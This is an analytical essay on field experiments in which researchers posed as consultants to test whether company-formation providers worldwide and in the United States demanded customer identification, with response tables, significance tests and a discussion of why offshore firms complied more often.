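The researchers never bought a company, because the consultants they posed as did not exist and signing legal documents in a false name would have been a crime. Once a provider had said which documents it needed, the researchers thanked it and wrote that their business needs had been met.

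The data therefore record what firms said they would require, and a firm might have behaved differently after taking an order. A provider that asked for nothing by email might have demanded a passport later, as the Singapore firm in Sharman's first study may have done. A compliant provider might also have been less strict in practice. It asked for a certified copy, but no consultant sent one, so nobody learned whether the firm would have noticed a forgery. Sharman's three earlier purchases give some reassurance that lax offers can be real, though three is few compared with 616.

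The list of providers is a more serious limitation of the overall percentages. The researchers wrote in 2012 that it captured a large share of the firms that form companies internationally, but nobody can check that without a register. In 2022 they described the providers as a convenience sample, meaning the ones they could find. Like Sharman's list, the list tends to leave out firms that find clients through go-betweens.

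Each firm also counts equally, whatever its size. If the biggest wholesalers are stricter than small retailers, most shell companies could have identified owners even though 22 per cent of replies asked for no identification. If the wholesalers are laxer, most could be anonymous. The experiment therefore measures how hard it is to find a willing seller, not what share of the world's shell companies are anonymous.

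These limits matter much less for comparisons between emails. Because the researchers randomly assigned the email versions to firms, the difference in results between two versions is a fair estimate of how the wording affected the firms on the list, however they found those firms.

### Deceiving the firms

The experiment depended on lying to several thousand businesses that had not agreed to take part. The researchers obtained clearance from a university review board, which approves research on human subjects. Following the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of principles for such research, they argue that deception is acceptable only if the burden is small, nobody suffers physical or emotional pain, the research cannot be done any other way, and the benefits are significant.

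The researchers estimated that a provider spent three to five minutes on each reply, or about 140 to 230 hours of unpaid work across 2,781 replies. That work was spread over many firms, and the emails resembled the inquiries that providers handle every day. The researchers destroyed all information identifying firms or people, so no one could be punished for an answer. They had a strong case that deception was necessary, since a business that breaks the identity rule is unlikely to admit it in a questionnaire.

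Other people may weigh deception more heavily. In *Subjects and Scholars' Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments*, Desposato (2018) asked scholars and members of the public to judge hypothetical field experiments, randomly varying the designs to find the most controversial features. Both groups reacted negatively to deception and to the absence of informed consent. Both objections are hard to answer here, because providers that knew about the study would have behaved better than usual. The researchers could have told the firms afterwards, but their closing message kept up the pretence.

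The four conditions also focus on the firms, though the experiment may have harmed other people too. The researchers used common names from Lebanon, Pakistan, Yemen and other places in a profile meant to look dangerous. A provider who received such an email might treat the next real consultant from Beirut with more suspicion, and no one measured whether that happened.

Destroying the records protected the firms that had answered honestly, but it also prevented the team from telling any regulator which providers had offered an anonymous company to a customer who looked like a terrorist financier.

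## What changed providers' behaviour: risk, rules, penalties and money

The researchers varied their emails to find out what makes providers more or less careful. Only a hint of terrorist financing and, in the United States, a mention of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) clearly reduced offers of an anonymous company. Most of the change came from firms that stopped answering, and hardly any from firms that started asking for documents. Citing the identity rule made no measurable difference, and a customer who looked corrupt got anonymous offers as easily as one who looked harmless.

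### What random assignment can compare

Because the researchers assigned the emails at random, a difference in results between two versions that is too large to be chance most likely comes from the wording. This holds only when the comparison includes every firm that received an email, because firms chose whether to reply. If a suspicious email put off careful firms while careless ones answered as usual, the share of lax replies would rise even though no firm had relaxed its checks.

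Shares of all approaches are therefore the sound basis for judging cause and effect, but they also depend on how many firms reply. When fewer reply, the shares of compliant replies, refusals and anonymous offers tend to fall together, so a lower compliance rate can mean that firms asked for fewer documents or only that fewer firms replied.

In their 2012 report, Findley and colleagues gave counts for six versions in the international sample and five in the American one. As percentages of all approaches, they come to:

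| Version | Approaches | Non-compliant | Partially compliant | Compliant | Refusal | No response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **International sample** | | | | | | |
| Placebo | 1,118 | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |
| FATF rule | 391 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 48.6 |
| FATF rule and penalties | 383 | 7.6 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 49.6 |
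| Extra money | 381 | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 49.9 |
| **United States sample** | | | | | | |
| Placebo | 829 | 11.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 12.8 | 72.6 |
| Corruption risk | 533 | 10.1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 78.2 |
| Terrorism risk | 557 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.0 | 82.2 |
| FATF rule | 549 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 11.3 | 76.0 |
| IRS | 553 | 7.6 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 9.8 | 79.9 |

The American rows don't quite add up to 100, because the published outcomes fall between 1 and 13 approaches short of each total.

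The placebo got more replies than any other version in both samples. Among the firms that did reply, the versions differ much less:

| Version | International: non-compliant, % of replies | International: compliant, % of replies | United States: non-compliant, % of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 15.7 | 34.3 | 43.0 |
| Corruption risk | 19.1 | 32.7 | 47.0 |
| Terrorism risk | 12.9 | 36.5 | 34.8 |
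| FATF rule | 17.4 | 32.8 | 41.9 |
| FATF rule and penalties | 15.0 | 31.6 | – |
| Extra money | 12.0 | 28.3 | – |
| IRS | – | – | 38.2 |

On a simple test, none of these gaps between a version and its placebo is wide enough to rule out chance.

### A customer from a corrupt country

The corruption email came from a consultant in one of eight countries: Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Equatorial Guinea, Papua New Guinea, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan or Uzbekistan. All eight were in the worst fifth of Transparency International's index of perceived corruption. The consultant also said he worked on government procurement, a field notorious for bribes.

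In the international sample, 53.6 per cent of firms didn't answer a customer who appeared to be a corrupt official, compared with 44.9 per cent for the harmless placebo customer. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about twice in a thousand experiments. But the share of firms that offered an anonymous company was almost the same, at 8.9 per cent for the corrupt official and 8.7 per cent for the placebo. The corrupt official would have needed 11.3 emails on average to get such an offer, and the placebo customer 11.5. The rise in unanswered emails was matched by fewer requests for documents and fewer refusals. On balance, then, the firms that stopped answering were ones that would otherwise have followed the rule or refused the customer, and those willing to sell anonymous companies were not deterred.

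Findley and colleagues were more pessimistic, writing that the corruption risk "actually reduced compliance significantly" because fewer foreign firms asked for certified documents and fewer American firms refused. The table shows both drops, but a simple test gives each about a 9 per cent probability of arising by chance, so they pass only the weaker of the two thresholds the researchers used. They also wrote that the firms that replied were less likely to demand certified documents than under the placebo, but the counts give 32.7 per cent against 34.3, a negligible difference. Most of the fall in compliance came from firms not replying, and a firm that ignores a suspicious stranger has broken no rule. The unchanged rate of offers of anonymous companies is more worrying.

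### A customer who might finance terrorism

In the terrorism email, the consultant was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who lived in Saudi Arabia and worked for Muslim charities. International guidance lists charities as a possible channel for terrorist money.

This version had the largest effect in the experiment. Anonymous offers fell from 8.7 to 5.4 per cent of approaches in the international sample and from 11.1 to 5.7 per cent in the United States. The share of approaches that received no reply rose by 13 percentage points internationally and by nearly 10 in the United States. The average number of emails needed to get an anonymous offer rose from 11.5 to 18.5 internationally and from 9 to 17.4 in the United States. That is a large percentage increase, but a terrorist would have to send only seven or eight more emails. One provider that received this version offered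 to form the company anonymously "for an extra $25".

Findley and colleagues called these results mixed, since requests for uncertified identification also fell internationally, from 16.5 to 11.1 per cent. Again, the fall was mostly due to firms not replying. Those that did reply were, if anything, slightly stricter than those in the placebo condition.

It's less clear what the firms were reacting to. The email changed the customer's nationality, residence, name and clients at once, so a provider that ignored it may have been thinking of terrorist financing or may have avoided customers with Arabic or Muslim names. Separating these explanations would take another version, such as an email from a Lebanese consultant who advised hotels, but none of the researchers' twelve versions allowed that comparison. The corruption email has the same problem, since it changed both the country and the line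 of work.

### The risk-based approach

Anti-money-laundering rules ask firms to take a risk-based approach, which means checking every customer but looking harder at the riskier ones. Close scrutiny is expensive, so firms are meant to concentrate it where crime is most likely. The researchers took some of their warning signs from the guidance, so a provider that had read it should have recognised them.

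If the risk-based approach worked, providers would ask more proof of risky customers than they ask of safe ones, or decline their business. Some did decline, mostly by not replying, but providers hardly increased their demands for proof. Among foreign firms willing to sell, 43 per cent asked the placebo customer for certified documents, compared with 40 per cent for the corrupt-looking customer and 48 per cent for the one who might finance terrorism. Neither difference from the placebo is statistically significant. In the United States, providers made almost no such demands to begin with, as only three of the 829 placebo approaches led to a request for certified documents.

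Findley and colleagues concluded that the risk-based approach was relatively ineffective against corrupt customers and only partly effective against terrorists. Their counts support this, but they didn't record reports to the authorities, so a firm that ignored the email and alerted the police would look the same as one that deleted it. Banks also work under the risk-based approach, and a later experiment tested them separately.

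Avoiding a customer also has limited effect when the customer can write to other firms. The corruption email did not reduce the share of approaches that ended in an offer of an anonymous company.

### Citing the rule and threatening penalties

Another version added a sentence saying that the FATF requires providers to identify their customers. This should have increased compliance if providers broke the rule because they didn't know it, but it made no measurable difference in either sample. Findley and colleagues concluded that ignorance does not explain why firms break the rule.

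That conclusion is probably right for many firms, but the test was mild. The information came from a stranger who also wanted secrecy, and a provider had little reason to take legal advice from him. It was also incomplete for American firms, because the FATF's standards bind governments and the United States had not made this one a legal requirement for providers.

Another version of the approach, sent only to foreign firms, cited the rule and mentioned legal penalties. Anonymous offers fell from 8.7 to 7.6 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Demands for certified documents also fell, from 18.9 to 15.9 per cent. Requests for weaker proof rose from 16.5 to 19.3 per cent of approaches, and from 30 to 38 per cent of replies. The mention of penalties may have led a few firms to ask for some proof, though less than the rule requires.

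### Naming the tax authority

American firms got a version of the email that named the IRS as the enforcer. Anonymous offers fell from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent, and the average number of emails needed to get one rose from 9 to 13.2. A threat from the IRS was more believable because the IRS can audit any American business, while the FATF writes standards and cannot fine a provider.

Accounts of this version's effect on compliance conflict. Zimmerman writes that naming the IRS significantly increased compliance. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2015), in *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law*, report that it reduced anonymous offers but also lowered compliance. Both accounts can be drawn from the table. Zimmerman evidently counts a fall in non-compliance as a rise in compliance. The 2012 report treats refusal as the only way American firms complied in practice, and by that measure compliance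 fell, because refusals dropped from 12.8 to 9.8 per cent.

Mentioning the IRS led some firms to avoid the customer but almost none to check who he was. The share of firms that did not reply was 7 percentage points higher after the IRS email than after the placebo. Requests for any kind of identification were about equally rare, at 14 of 553 approaches after the IRS email and 16 of 829 after the placebo. Among firms that replied, 38 per cent still offered an anonymous company, compared with 43 per cent under the placebo.

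### Offering extra money

The remaining version in the table, again used only with foreign firms, offered to pay a premium. The international guidance lists such offers as a warning sign, so this one should have made a careful provider more suspicious and a greedy one less so.

Findley and colleagues report that the greedy response prevailed. Their summary says that demands for certified documents "fell precipitously" and concludes that a significant proportion of providers "can be bribed to flout international rules". The rate fell from 18.9 to 14.2 per cent, and a short calculation can check whether chance could explain the difference.

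Of 1,118 placebo approaches, 211 led to a demand for certified documents, and of 381 premium approaches, 54 did. The difference between the two rates is

0.1887 − 0.1417 = 0.0470

If the offer of money had no effect, both groups would share one underlying rate, best estimated by pooling them: 265 of 1,499, or 0.1768. The standard error, which measures how far apart two such groups typically drift by luck, is

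√[0.1768 × 0.8232 × (1/1,118 + 1/381)] ≈ 0.0226

The difference divided by its standard error gives z ≈ 2.1, just above the 1.96 needed for significance at the conventional 5 per cent level. If money made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still occur in about 4 experiments out of 100. The test treats every approach as independent, although the researchers wrote to firms twice.

The fall in demands for certified documents is therefore plausible, but bribery describes it poorly, because offering money did not buy more anonymity. Offers to form a company without identification fell from 8.7 to 6.0 per cent, so the number of emails needed to get one rose from 11.5 to 16.6. That drop is not statistically significant either, but a successful bribe would have made such offers more common. Refusals rose slightly. The only lax outcome that became more common was partial compliance, which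 rose by about one percentage point. At most, some providers that would have wanted a certified passport copy accepted a plain scan.

Findley and colleagues describe the offer in one place as payment for waiving identity documents and in another as a premium "to maintain confidentiality". Providers routinely and legally sell confidentiality, for instance by supplying a nominee director for a fee. A provider could have accepted the premium for that service and kept the client's passport on file without breaking any rule.

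### Forty-five comparisons

A z of 2.1 would be more persuasive if it came from the only test. The international table compares five versions with the placebo on five outcomes, and the American table compares four, which makes 45 comparisons. If no version had any effect, about two of the 45 would still be expected to pass the 5 per cent threshold. The 2012 report makes the common mistake of describing that threshold as a 1 in 20 probability that chance produced the result. It is the probability of getting a result that extreme when there is no effect.

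A strict correction divides the 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so a result needs a z of about 3.3 to be significant. Only the terrorism email meets this standard, for silence in both samples and for the drop in anonymous offers in the United States. The rise in silence after the corruption and IRS emails comes close, with a z of about 3.1 in each case, but the premium result does not. The correction is stricter than necessary, since the outcomes are related and the researchers planned their main comparisons in advance, but its ranking of the results is sensible.

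The shared placebo is another reason for caution. All five other international versions had lower compliance rates than the placebo, including the one that merely cited the rule. If the firms that received the placebo happened to be a little stricter than average, all five would look worse. The four versions that didn't mention money averaged 15.8 per cent compliance, which is statistically indistinguishable from the premium version's 14.2 per cent. So the experiment can't show that money loosened standards any more than a reminder of the law did.

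### Why do people obey rules?

The team also used the emails to test theories of why anyone obeys international law. *Does International Law Matter?*, by Baradaran, Findley and colleagues, examines whether people comply because they fear penalties or because they want to behave appropriately. In their 2013 article, Findley and colleagues compared three schools of thought. Managerialists think most violations come from ignorance or incapacity, so telling people the rule should help. Rationalists think people weigh costs and benefits, so threatening penalties should help. Constructivists think people want to act as a respectable member of their community would, so appealing to shared norms should help. Each theory got its own email, and a fourth version came from an American customer.

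None of the predictions held up. Neither citing the standard nor having an American customer significantly affected compliance. Firms that read about penalties were significantly less likely to reply and less likely to comply. The appeal to norms, in which the customer said he wanted to follow international standards, may have increased non-compliance, but the paper reports only "some evidence" of this. It describes the results as anomalies for the leading theories.

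The penalties result is less anomalous than it looks, because a provider that fears punishment can drop the customer, which is easier than checking his documents. A rationalist could therefore treat the lower reply rate as evidence that providers feared penalties, and the lower compliance rate as a by-product of fewer replies. The 2012 table is harder for rationalists to explain, because anonymous offers barely changed. If providers feared penalties, the firms with the most to fear should have reacted most. The norms result also has an innocent explanation, which is that a customer who volunteers that he respects the rules may seem safer, so a provider may ask him for less.

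The 2015 article covers 1,793 firms in 177 countries and 1,722 in the United States. In it, Findley and colleagues test whether reward, law or risk changes behaviour, rather than comparing schools of thought. They found that mentioning international law had no significant effect, while mentioning the IRS, which represented domestic law, reduced anonymous offers. The contrast is suggestive, but they did not test the two kinds of law side by side, since American firms never received the version threatening FATF penalties and foreign firms never received one naming their own tax office.

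Every prompt also came from the customer, and mentioning a penalty doesn't make an inspection more likely, so the emails could test only whether a reminder changes behaviour. Enforcement varies by country, and firms in places that license and audit providers had reason to take the reminder seriously. Allred and colleagues found that firms in offshore centres responded more to such prompts than firms elsewhere did.

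## Why offshore providers asked for identity more often than onshore ones

A provider's location affected its answer more than anything the customer wrote. In their 2012 report, Findley and colleagues found that getting one anonymous offer took an average of 25.2 approaches in offshore centres, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in OECD countries, a measure they call the Dodgy Shopping Count. The researchers assigned emails to firms at random but could not assign firms to countries, so the experiment shows the gap but not its cause. The best explanation is that large states pressed small ones to regulate their providers and were slow to regulate their own, though the evidence for this is circumstantial.

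### Two figures for rich countries

By these counts, about 4 per cent of approaches to offshore firms brought a non-compliant offer, compared with 8 per cent in developing countries and 13 per cent in OECD countries. Findley and colleagues repeat the offshore and developing-country counts in their 2022 paper but give the OECD count as "around 10", without explaining the change.

The likely reason is that the 2022 figure includes the large American sample, which the 2012 report analysed separately. The figure of 7.8 comes from the international sample, which had 444 firms in other OECD countries and 63 in the United States. At two approaches each and a rate of 12.8 per cent, those firms would have made about 130 non-compliant offers in 1,014 approaches. The American sample produced another 274 in 2,996. Together that gives

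(130 + 274) / (1,014 + 2,996) ≈ 0.101

or a count of 9.9. On this reckoning rich countries did only slightly worse than developing ones, but a customer was still two and a half times as likely to get an anonymous offer from a firm there as from one offshore.

### Jersey, Canada and the countries between

The 2012 report also ranks about sixty countries that received at least 25 approaches. In eight of them, no provider made a non-compliant offer: Jersey, the Cayman Islands, the Bahamas, the Seychelles, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan, Denmark and Israel. The United Kingdom, Australia and Canada were near the bottom, and Kenya was last.

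The offshore and onshore groups overlap in the rankings. Denmark and Israel belong to the OECD, while Barbados ranked only just above the United Kingdom and Panama ranked in the lower half.

Individual countries' positions in the ranking are also unreliable. The researchers wrote to most firms twice, so 25 approaches could have reached only 13 firms. A country with a true non-compliance rate of 8.6 per cent, the average for the whole experiment, would have about an 11 per cent chance (0.914²⁵) of showing no non-compliant offers in 25 approaches. About six out of sixty such countries would get a perfect record by luck. With 100 approaches, the chance falls to about one in 8,000. The ranking is therefore better evidence about types of country than about any single country, such as Jordan.

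### More answers and more demands for proof

The 2017 study by Allred and colleagues allows a closer comparison, because every customer in it came from a rich country with little corruption. Its 2,161 requests to 1,639 firms used the placebo and the versions about the FATF rule, penalties and norms. Combining all four gives these results, as percentages of approaches:

| Outcome | Offshore centres | OECD countries | Developing countries |
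|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 33.5 | 46.6 | 55.5 |
| Refusal | 6.5 | 12.8 | 10.2 |
| Certified documents required | 36.5 | 13.3 | 9.6 |
| Weaker proof required | 18.8 | 14.3 | 16.8 |
| No documents required | 4.8 | 13.1 | 7.9 |
| Number of approaches | 589 | 580 | 992 |

Offshore firms demanded certified documents almost three times as often as firms in OECD countries. They also answered more emails, so a lower response rate can't explain why they offered anonymous companies less often. Offshore firms asked for no documents in 7 per cent of their replies, compared with 25 per cent for firms in OECD countries and 18 per cent for those in developing countries. By a simple test, a gap this large between offshore and OECD firms would arise by chance less than one time in a million. The test overstates the certainty because firms in one country share laws and regulators, but the gap is wide enough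 to survive a large correction.

The evidence that developing countries outperform rich ones is much weaker. Firms in developing countries made fewer offers to form anonymous companies, but they also demanded certified documents less often, and more than half did not reply.

The offshore advantage is less clear if accepting weaker proof of identity also counts as a failure. By that measure, firms failed in 23.6 per cent of approaches offshore, 27.4 per cent in OECD countries and 24.7 per cent in developing countries, and the difference between offshore and OECD firms could easily be chance. Offshore firms replied to more people, so they also accepted weak proof from more people. They still did better when only replies are counted, with 36 per cent of replies falling short of the full standard offshore and 51 per cent in OECD countries.

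### Who reacted to a reminder

Allred and colleagues emphasise that offshore firms were sensitive to mentions of international law. Firms in OECD countries showed no significant reaction to any of the three reminders, on any outcome. Offshore firms did react, but not always by becoming stricter:

| Offshore firms, % of approaches | Placebo | FATF rule | Penalties | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 34.8 | 25.7 | 45.3 | 22.9 |
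| Refusal | 5.7 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 14.5 |
| Certified documents required | 39.8 | 40.6 | 23.6 | 36.1 |
| Weaker proof required | 15.7 | 24.8 | 22.6 | 18.1 |
| No documents required | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 8.4 |

None of the reminders led offshore firms to demand certified documents noticeably more often, and mentioning penalties sharply reduced such demands. The researchers suspect that firms that would have followed the rule ignored the email instead. This would explain most of the drop but perhaps not all, since the share of firms that didn't reply rose by about 10 percentage points while the share demanding certified documents fell by 16. Some firms may have settled for weaker proof.

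The appeal to norms made offshore firms refuse more often. In that email the customer said he and the provider both wanted to do the right thing as reputable businessmen, then asked to avoid giving personal details. Allred and colleagues suggest this looked insincere. The result is based on only 12 refusals in 83 approaches. However, both this effect and the effect of mentioning penalties remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

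Firms in developing countries reacted to emails citing the FATF rule mainly by not replying, and their non-response rate rose from 51 to 65 per cent. Offshore firms were the only group that replied more often when a customer mentioned the rule.

Offshore providers may have asked for identity more often because they knew the global standards better. In a survey after the experiment, about 70 per cent of firms said they were unaware of the standards, and awareness was higher offshore. The true share of unaware firms was probably lower, because a firm that breaks a rule has a reason to claim it never heard of it.

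### Official grades and actual practice

If the regulation of providers explains the gap, firms should be more careful in countries with better rules, and so in countries with better grades in the FATF's evaluations. FATF assessors send questionnaires, visit the country and debate the results, then grade the country on each recommendation, from non-compliant to compliant.

Allred and colleagues compared the grades with their own results for three recommendations, which cover customer checks by banks, the same checks by providers, and governments' access to beneficial owners. The grades accounted for 0.1 per cent of the variation between countries (R²) for the rule on banks, 0.09 per cent for the rule on providers, and just under 4 per cent for the rule on beneficial owners. A country one grade higher on the beneficial-ownership rule had a compliance rate about six percentage points higher.

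The FATF's grades had little chance of predicting more accurately which countries' providers would ask for identity. On the rule for providers, the FATF gave 114 of 162 countries the lowest grade and none the highest, so the grades varied too little to explain much of the difference between countries. The researchers also had only a few replies from many countries, which weakens any correlation. A government would still have learned almost nothing from the grades about which countries' providers to distrust.

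The Regulation of Illicit Financial Flows (RIFF) dataset, a separate index of laws, did better. It records the laws of 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015, including rules on customer checks, suspicious transaction reports, bearer shares and the registration of beneficial owners. It combines these into one score with factor analysis, a method that finds the main pattern shared by many indicators, so nobody had to decide how much each law should count.

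In their 2022 paper, Findley and colleagues plotted the 2010 scores against providers' behaviour in the experiment, leaving out jurisdictions with fewer than ten replies. The r² was 0.17, so the laws accounted for about a sixth of the variation, a relationship they call "relatively strong". It is stronger than the match with FATF grades, but the two aren't directly comparable, because RIFF covers far more laws and concentrates on financial centres. If the chart includes only the 22 jurisdictions named on it, a correlation this strong would appear by chance about 6 times in 100.

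Providers in the United States did much worse than American laws would predict, and British providers did somewhat worse than British laws would. British providers also did worse than those in the United Kingdom's overseas territories and dependencies, several of which are leading offshore centres.

### Licences and inspections

The experiment alone can't explain why offshore firms complied more. This is the main complaint in Deflem's (2014) *Book review*, a sociologist's assessment of the team's book. Deflem admired the rigour of the work but thought it established regularities without a theory to make sense of them, and lacked the detailed knowledge of particular cases that might reveal the mechanism.

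Findley and colleagues credit the remedy they recommend, licensing and inspection. They noted in 2012 that several countries which regulate providers had near-perfect records.

Requiring a licence isn't enough by itself. All European Union countries required one, according to Sharman's policy brief, yet Ireland, Lithuania, Poland and the Czech Republic ranked near the bottom of the 2012 list, while Denmark had no non-compliant offers. The difference may come from how often regulators inspect firms and how severely they punish them, but the researchers did not measure either. Jersey's perfect record may not be due to licensing alone, because its company register also recorded beneficial owners.

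### Pressure on small states

The difference in regulation also needs explaining, since rich countries had more money to spend on regulation. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) attribute the result to an international campaign against tax havens that began in the late 1990s, in their book chapter *Overall compliance, tax havens, OECD and developing countries*.

Allred and colleagues explain that such a campaign could work because offshore centres have little power and forming companies is a large part of their economies. Being blacklisted by the FATF could therefore do them serious damage. Large states, by contrast, founded the FATF and, according to the 2012 report, dominated it.

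The timing of reforms in the RIFF data fits the explanation that outside pressure led offshore centres to tighten their rules. In 1990 nearly every country had weak laws against illicit money. By 2000 most large developed economies had improved theirs, partly because of the American campaign against drugs, while most offshore centres lagged behind. By 2010, after large states and international organisations had spent a decade pressing them to reform, offshore centres generally had the stronger laws.

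The pressure continued after the experiment. Britain extended two regulations on corruption and terrorist financing to the Cayman Islands, according to *US lands top spot as world's biggest enabler of financial secrecy*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

Other causes may also have contributed, and pressure explains differences among offshore centres less well. Panama and Barbados had the same kind of incentive as Jersey but ranked far below it.

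Offshore centres probably reformed because others forced them to, so a critic might give them little credit. Findley and colleagues concede this but argue that it doesn't excuse large, rich states for applying the rules less strictly at home. A copy of the customer's passport helps police trace a company, whatever led the provider to keep it.

### Reputation and cost

Offshore centres might also protect their reputations without any outside threat. A jurisdiction that depends on selling companies to foreigners has a lot to lose from a scandal, whereas a British provider's misconduct hardly affects the rest of the British economy. This motive is plausible, but the studies can't separate it from outside pressure, because a blacklist works largely by damaging a jurisdiction's reputation.

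Cost seems a weaker explanation. Findley and colleagues argue that if enforcement were expensive, poor countries would do worse than rich ones. Poor countries did not do worse, so the researchers conclude that rich governments were unwilling to enforce the rules, not unable to. This comparison is weaker evidence than they suggest, because firms in developing countries rarely demanded certified documents and many never replied. Offshore centres provide better evidence. Small jurisdictions such as Dominica and the Seychelles got most of their providers to avoid anonymous offers, so it is hard to believe that Canada or Australia couldn't have afforded to do the same.

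Cost could still matter to the firm. A provider that sells cheap companies in large numbers makes little on each sale, and it may lose customers to a rival if it asks for notarised documents. It loses less by asking if every local rival has to ask too. No study in the series tested this directly.

### Secrecy that the emails did not test

The emails tested whether a provider identifies its customer. In its response, *New report* (2012), Tax Justice Network, the campaign group that publishes the Financial Secrecy Index, welcomed the results but cautioned that the study "tests just one issue", whereas the index then used 15 indicators. By 2025, the index used 20 indicators and scored jurisdictions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more secrecy (Tax Justice Network, 2025).

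The offshore centres look much worse on those scores. BVI News' *BVI ranked in top 20 countries enabling financial secrecy* (2025) gives 73 for the Cayman Islands, 72 for the British Virgin Islands and 45 for the United Kingdom. This doesn't contradict the experiment, because a country can require its providers to keep passport copies and still allow other kinds of secrecy. It may refuse to share tax information with foreign governments, protect bank records by law, or let people put assets in unregistered trusts. RIFF, which draws on the index, has separate indicators for all of these. The law may also forbid a provider that follows the identity rules to answer a foreign tax inspector.

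The index's ranking reflects both a jurisdiction's secrecy score and how much financial business it does with foreigners. It is based on the cube of the score multiplied by the cube root of that volume. In 2025 the Cayman Islands ranked 19th and the United Kingdom 20th, although their scores were 73 and 45. For the two to tie, Britain's volume would have to be (73/45)⁹, or nearly 80 times, as large. The United States ranked first that year. A high rank therefore doesn't mean that a country's providers are careless.

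The network also denied that the study had overturned a consensus. Findley and colleagues had written that campaigners and governments wrongly blamed tax havens for secret shell companies. The network replied that it had long thought large countries were the main problem, above all the United Kingdom with its "spider's web" of satellite havens. Its objection to the phrase "tax haven" is partly justified. Allred and colleagues took their list from the OECD's classification, while the RIFF compilers treat Switzerland and Luxembourg as offshore jurisdictions even though both are OECD members. Moving a few countries between groups would change the counts, though probably not enough to close a threefold gap.

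Tax Justice Network's *Introducing the Real Estate Secrecy Index* (2026) gives Canada and Australia the worst possible score, 100, for secrecy about who owns real estate. The United Kingdom scores 80 and Denmark scores zero. These scores match the countries' positions in the 2012 ranking. The United Arab Emirates also scores 100, but it had a perfect record in the email experiment, so a country's strictness about one kind of ownership is a poor guide to its strictness about another.

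### Firms that a search does not find

Like Sharman's first list, the sample favours visible firms, which are probably more careful than hidden ones. Allred and colleagues consider this bias conservative because it understates non-compliance.

The measured offshore lead could be too large if web searches missed more of the careless sellers offshore than onshore. There is some reason to suspect that they did. Where the law requires a licence, a firm that wants to sell anonymous companies has to be discreet, so a web search would miss it. Where the law requires none, the same firm can advertise, and a search would find it. Nobody knows how many firms the searches missed.

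A visible firm may also be more careful in writing than in conversation. No Seychelles provider made a non-compliant offer by email, but one that undercover journalists visited in 2012 offered them anonymity in person. Allred and colleagues warn against extending their findings to telephone calls and meetings.

Finally, the customer in the experiment always wrote to the provider himself. A firm that sells through intermediaries may rely on them to know the client, as the provider in the Bangkok case said it had done. The experiment therefore tested only direct sales, and many of the clients who matter most to the police may never email a provider themselves. In 2016 a leak of 11.5 million documents from a Panamanian provider showed how heads of state and wealthy people used shell companies, some of them to launder money or evade sanctions.

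## Providers in the United States and its states

American firms made up nearly half of those contacted in the 2010–2012 experiment. Most never answered, and about four in five replies from firms willing to sell a company did not ask for an identity document. No federal law required them to ask. In 2021 Congress passed a law to collect owners' names by other means, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States.

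### Few replies and fewer questions

Findley and colleagues reported in 2022 that the sample of only American firms received 2,996 approaches. The experiment's other approaches went to firms in other countries and to the 63 American firms in the international sample.

| Outcome | US sample: approaches | Share of approaches | Share of replies | International sample: approaches | Share of approaches | Share of replies |
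|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 2,336 | 78.0% | – | 2,029 | 48.9% | – |
| Refusal | 324 | 10.8% | 49.1% | 423 | 10.2% | 19.9% |
| Some identity document required | 62 | 2.1% | 9.4% | 1,356 | 32.7% | 63.9% |
| No identity document required | 274 | 9.1% | 41.5% | 342 | 8.2% | 16.1% |
| Total | 2,996 | 100% | 660 replies | 4,150 | 100% | 2,121 replies |

The 2012 report, which used slightly different totals, put non-compliance at 9.2 per cent of approaches in the United States and 8.4 per cent internationally. As a share of replies, it gave 41.5 and 16.5 per cent. So American firms look about as lax as others by one measure and two and a half times as lax by the other. The two measures are connected, because the share of approaches that end in a non-compliant offer is the reply rate multiplied by the non-compliant share of replies:

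United States: 0.220 × 0.415 ≈ 0.091

International: 0.511 × 0.161 ≈ 0.082

Americans replied less than half as often, which cancelled out most of the difference in how they treated the customers they did answer.

Findley and colleagues concluded from the first pair of figures, 9.1 and 8.2 per cent, that an anonymous company is easier to obtain in the United States than in the rest of the world. Those figures are weak evidence, because a gap at least that wide would appear in about one experiment in six even if the true rates were equal. The gap among replies is far too wide to be due to chance.

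Leaving out refusals makes the contrast greater. Of the 336 American replies from firms willing to sell, 274 (82 per cent) included no request for an identity document, compared with 20 per cent in the international sample. Leaving out refusals also gives the fairest comparison with the earlier studies, which counted only firms that had offered a company and a price. In those, 24 of 27 American providers (89 per cent) asked for nothing. The results are close, even though the earlier studies used a short list of firms and the later one searched the whole country.

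American firms hardly ever asked for certified documents. The 2012 report lists 10 of the 1,722 firms as doing so and gives the proportion as 0.00058, which should be 0.0058, or 0.58 per cent. The ten are replies rather than firms, since they match the number of compliant replies in the report's own table. The researchers wrote to most firms twice, so as few as five firms may have sent all ten. Ten is 3 per cent of the 336 replies from willing sellers.

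### Law firms and incorporation services

The searches for American firms found incorporation services, which specialise in selling companies, often online, and business law firms, which form companies as one task among many. Incorporation services replied to 55.5 per cent of approaches, and law firms to only 16.6 per cent.

The published totals give an overall reply rate of 22 per cent. If the sample held only law firms and incorporation services, that rate implies that roughly one approach in seven went to an incorporation service, and that these approaches produced more than a third of the replies. The national figures therefore mainly describe law firms, most of which ignored the email.

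Findley and colleagues suggest that so many American firms did not reply because they serve only domestic clients. Nearly all of these firms also ignored a harmless follow-up email, which fits this explanation.

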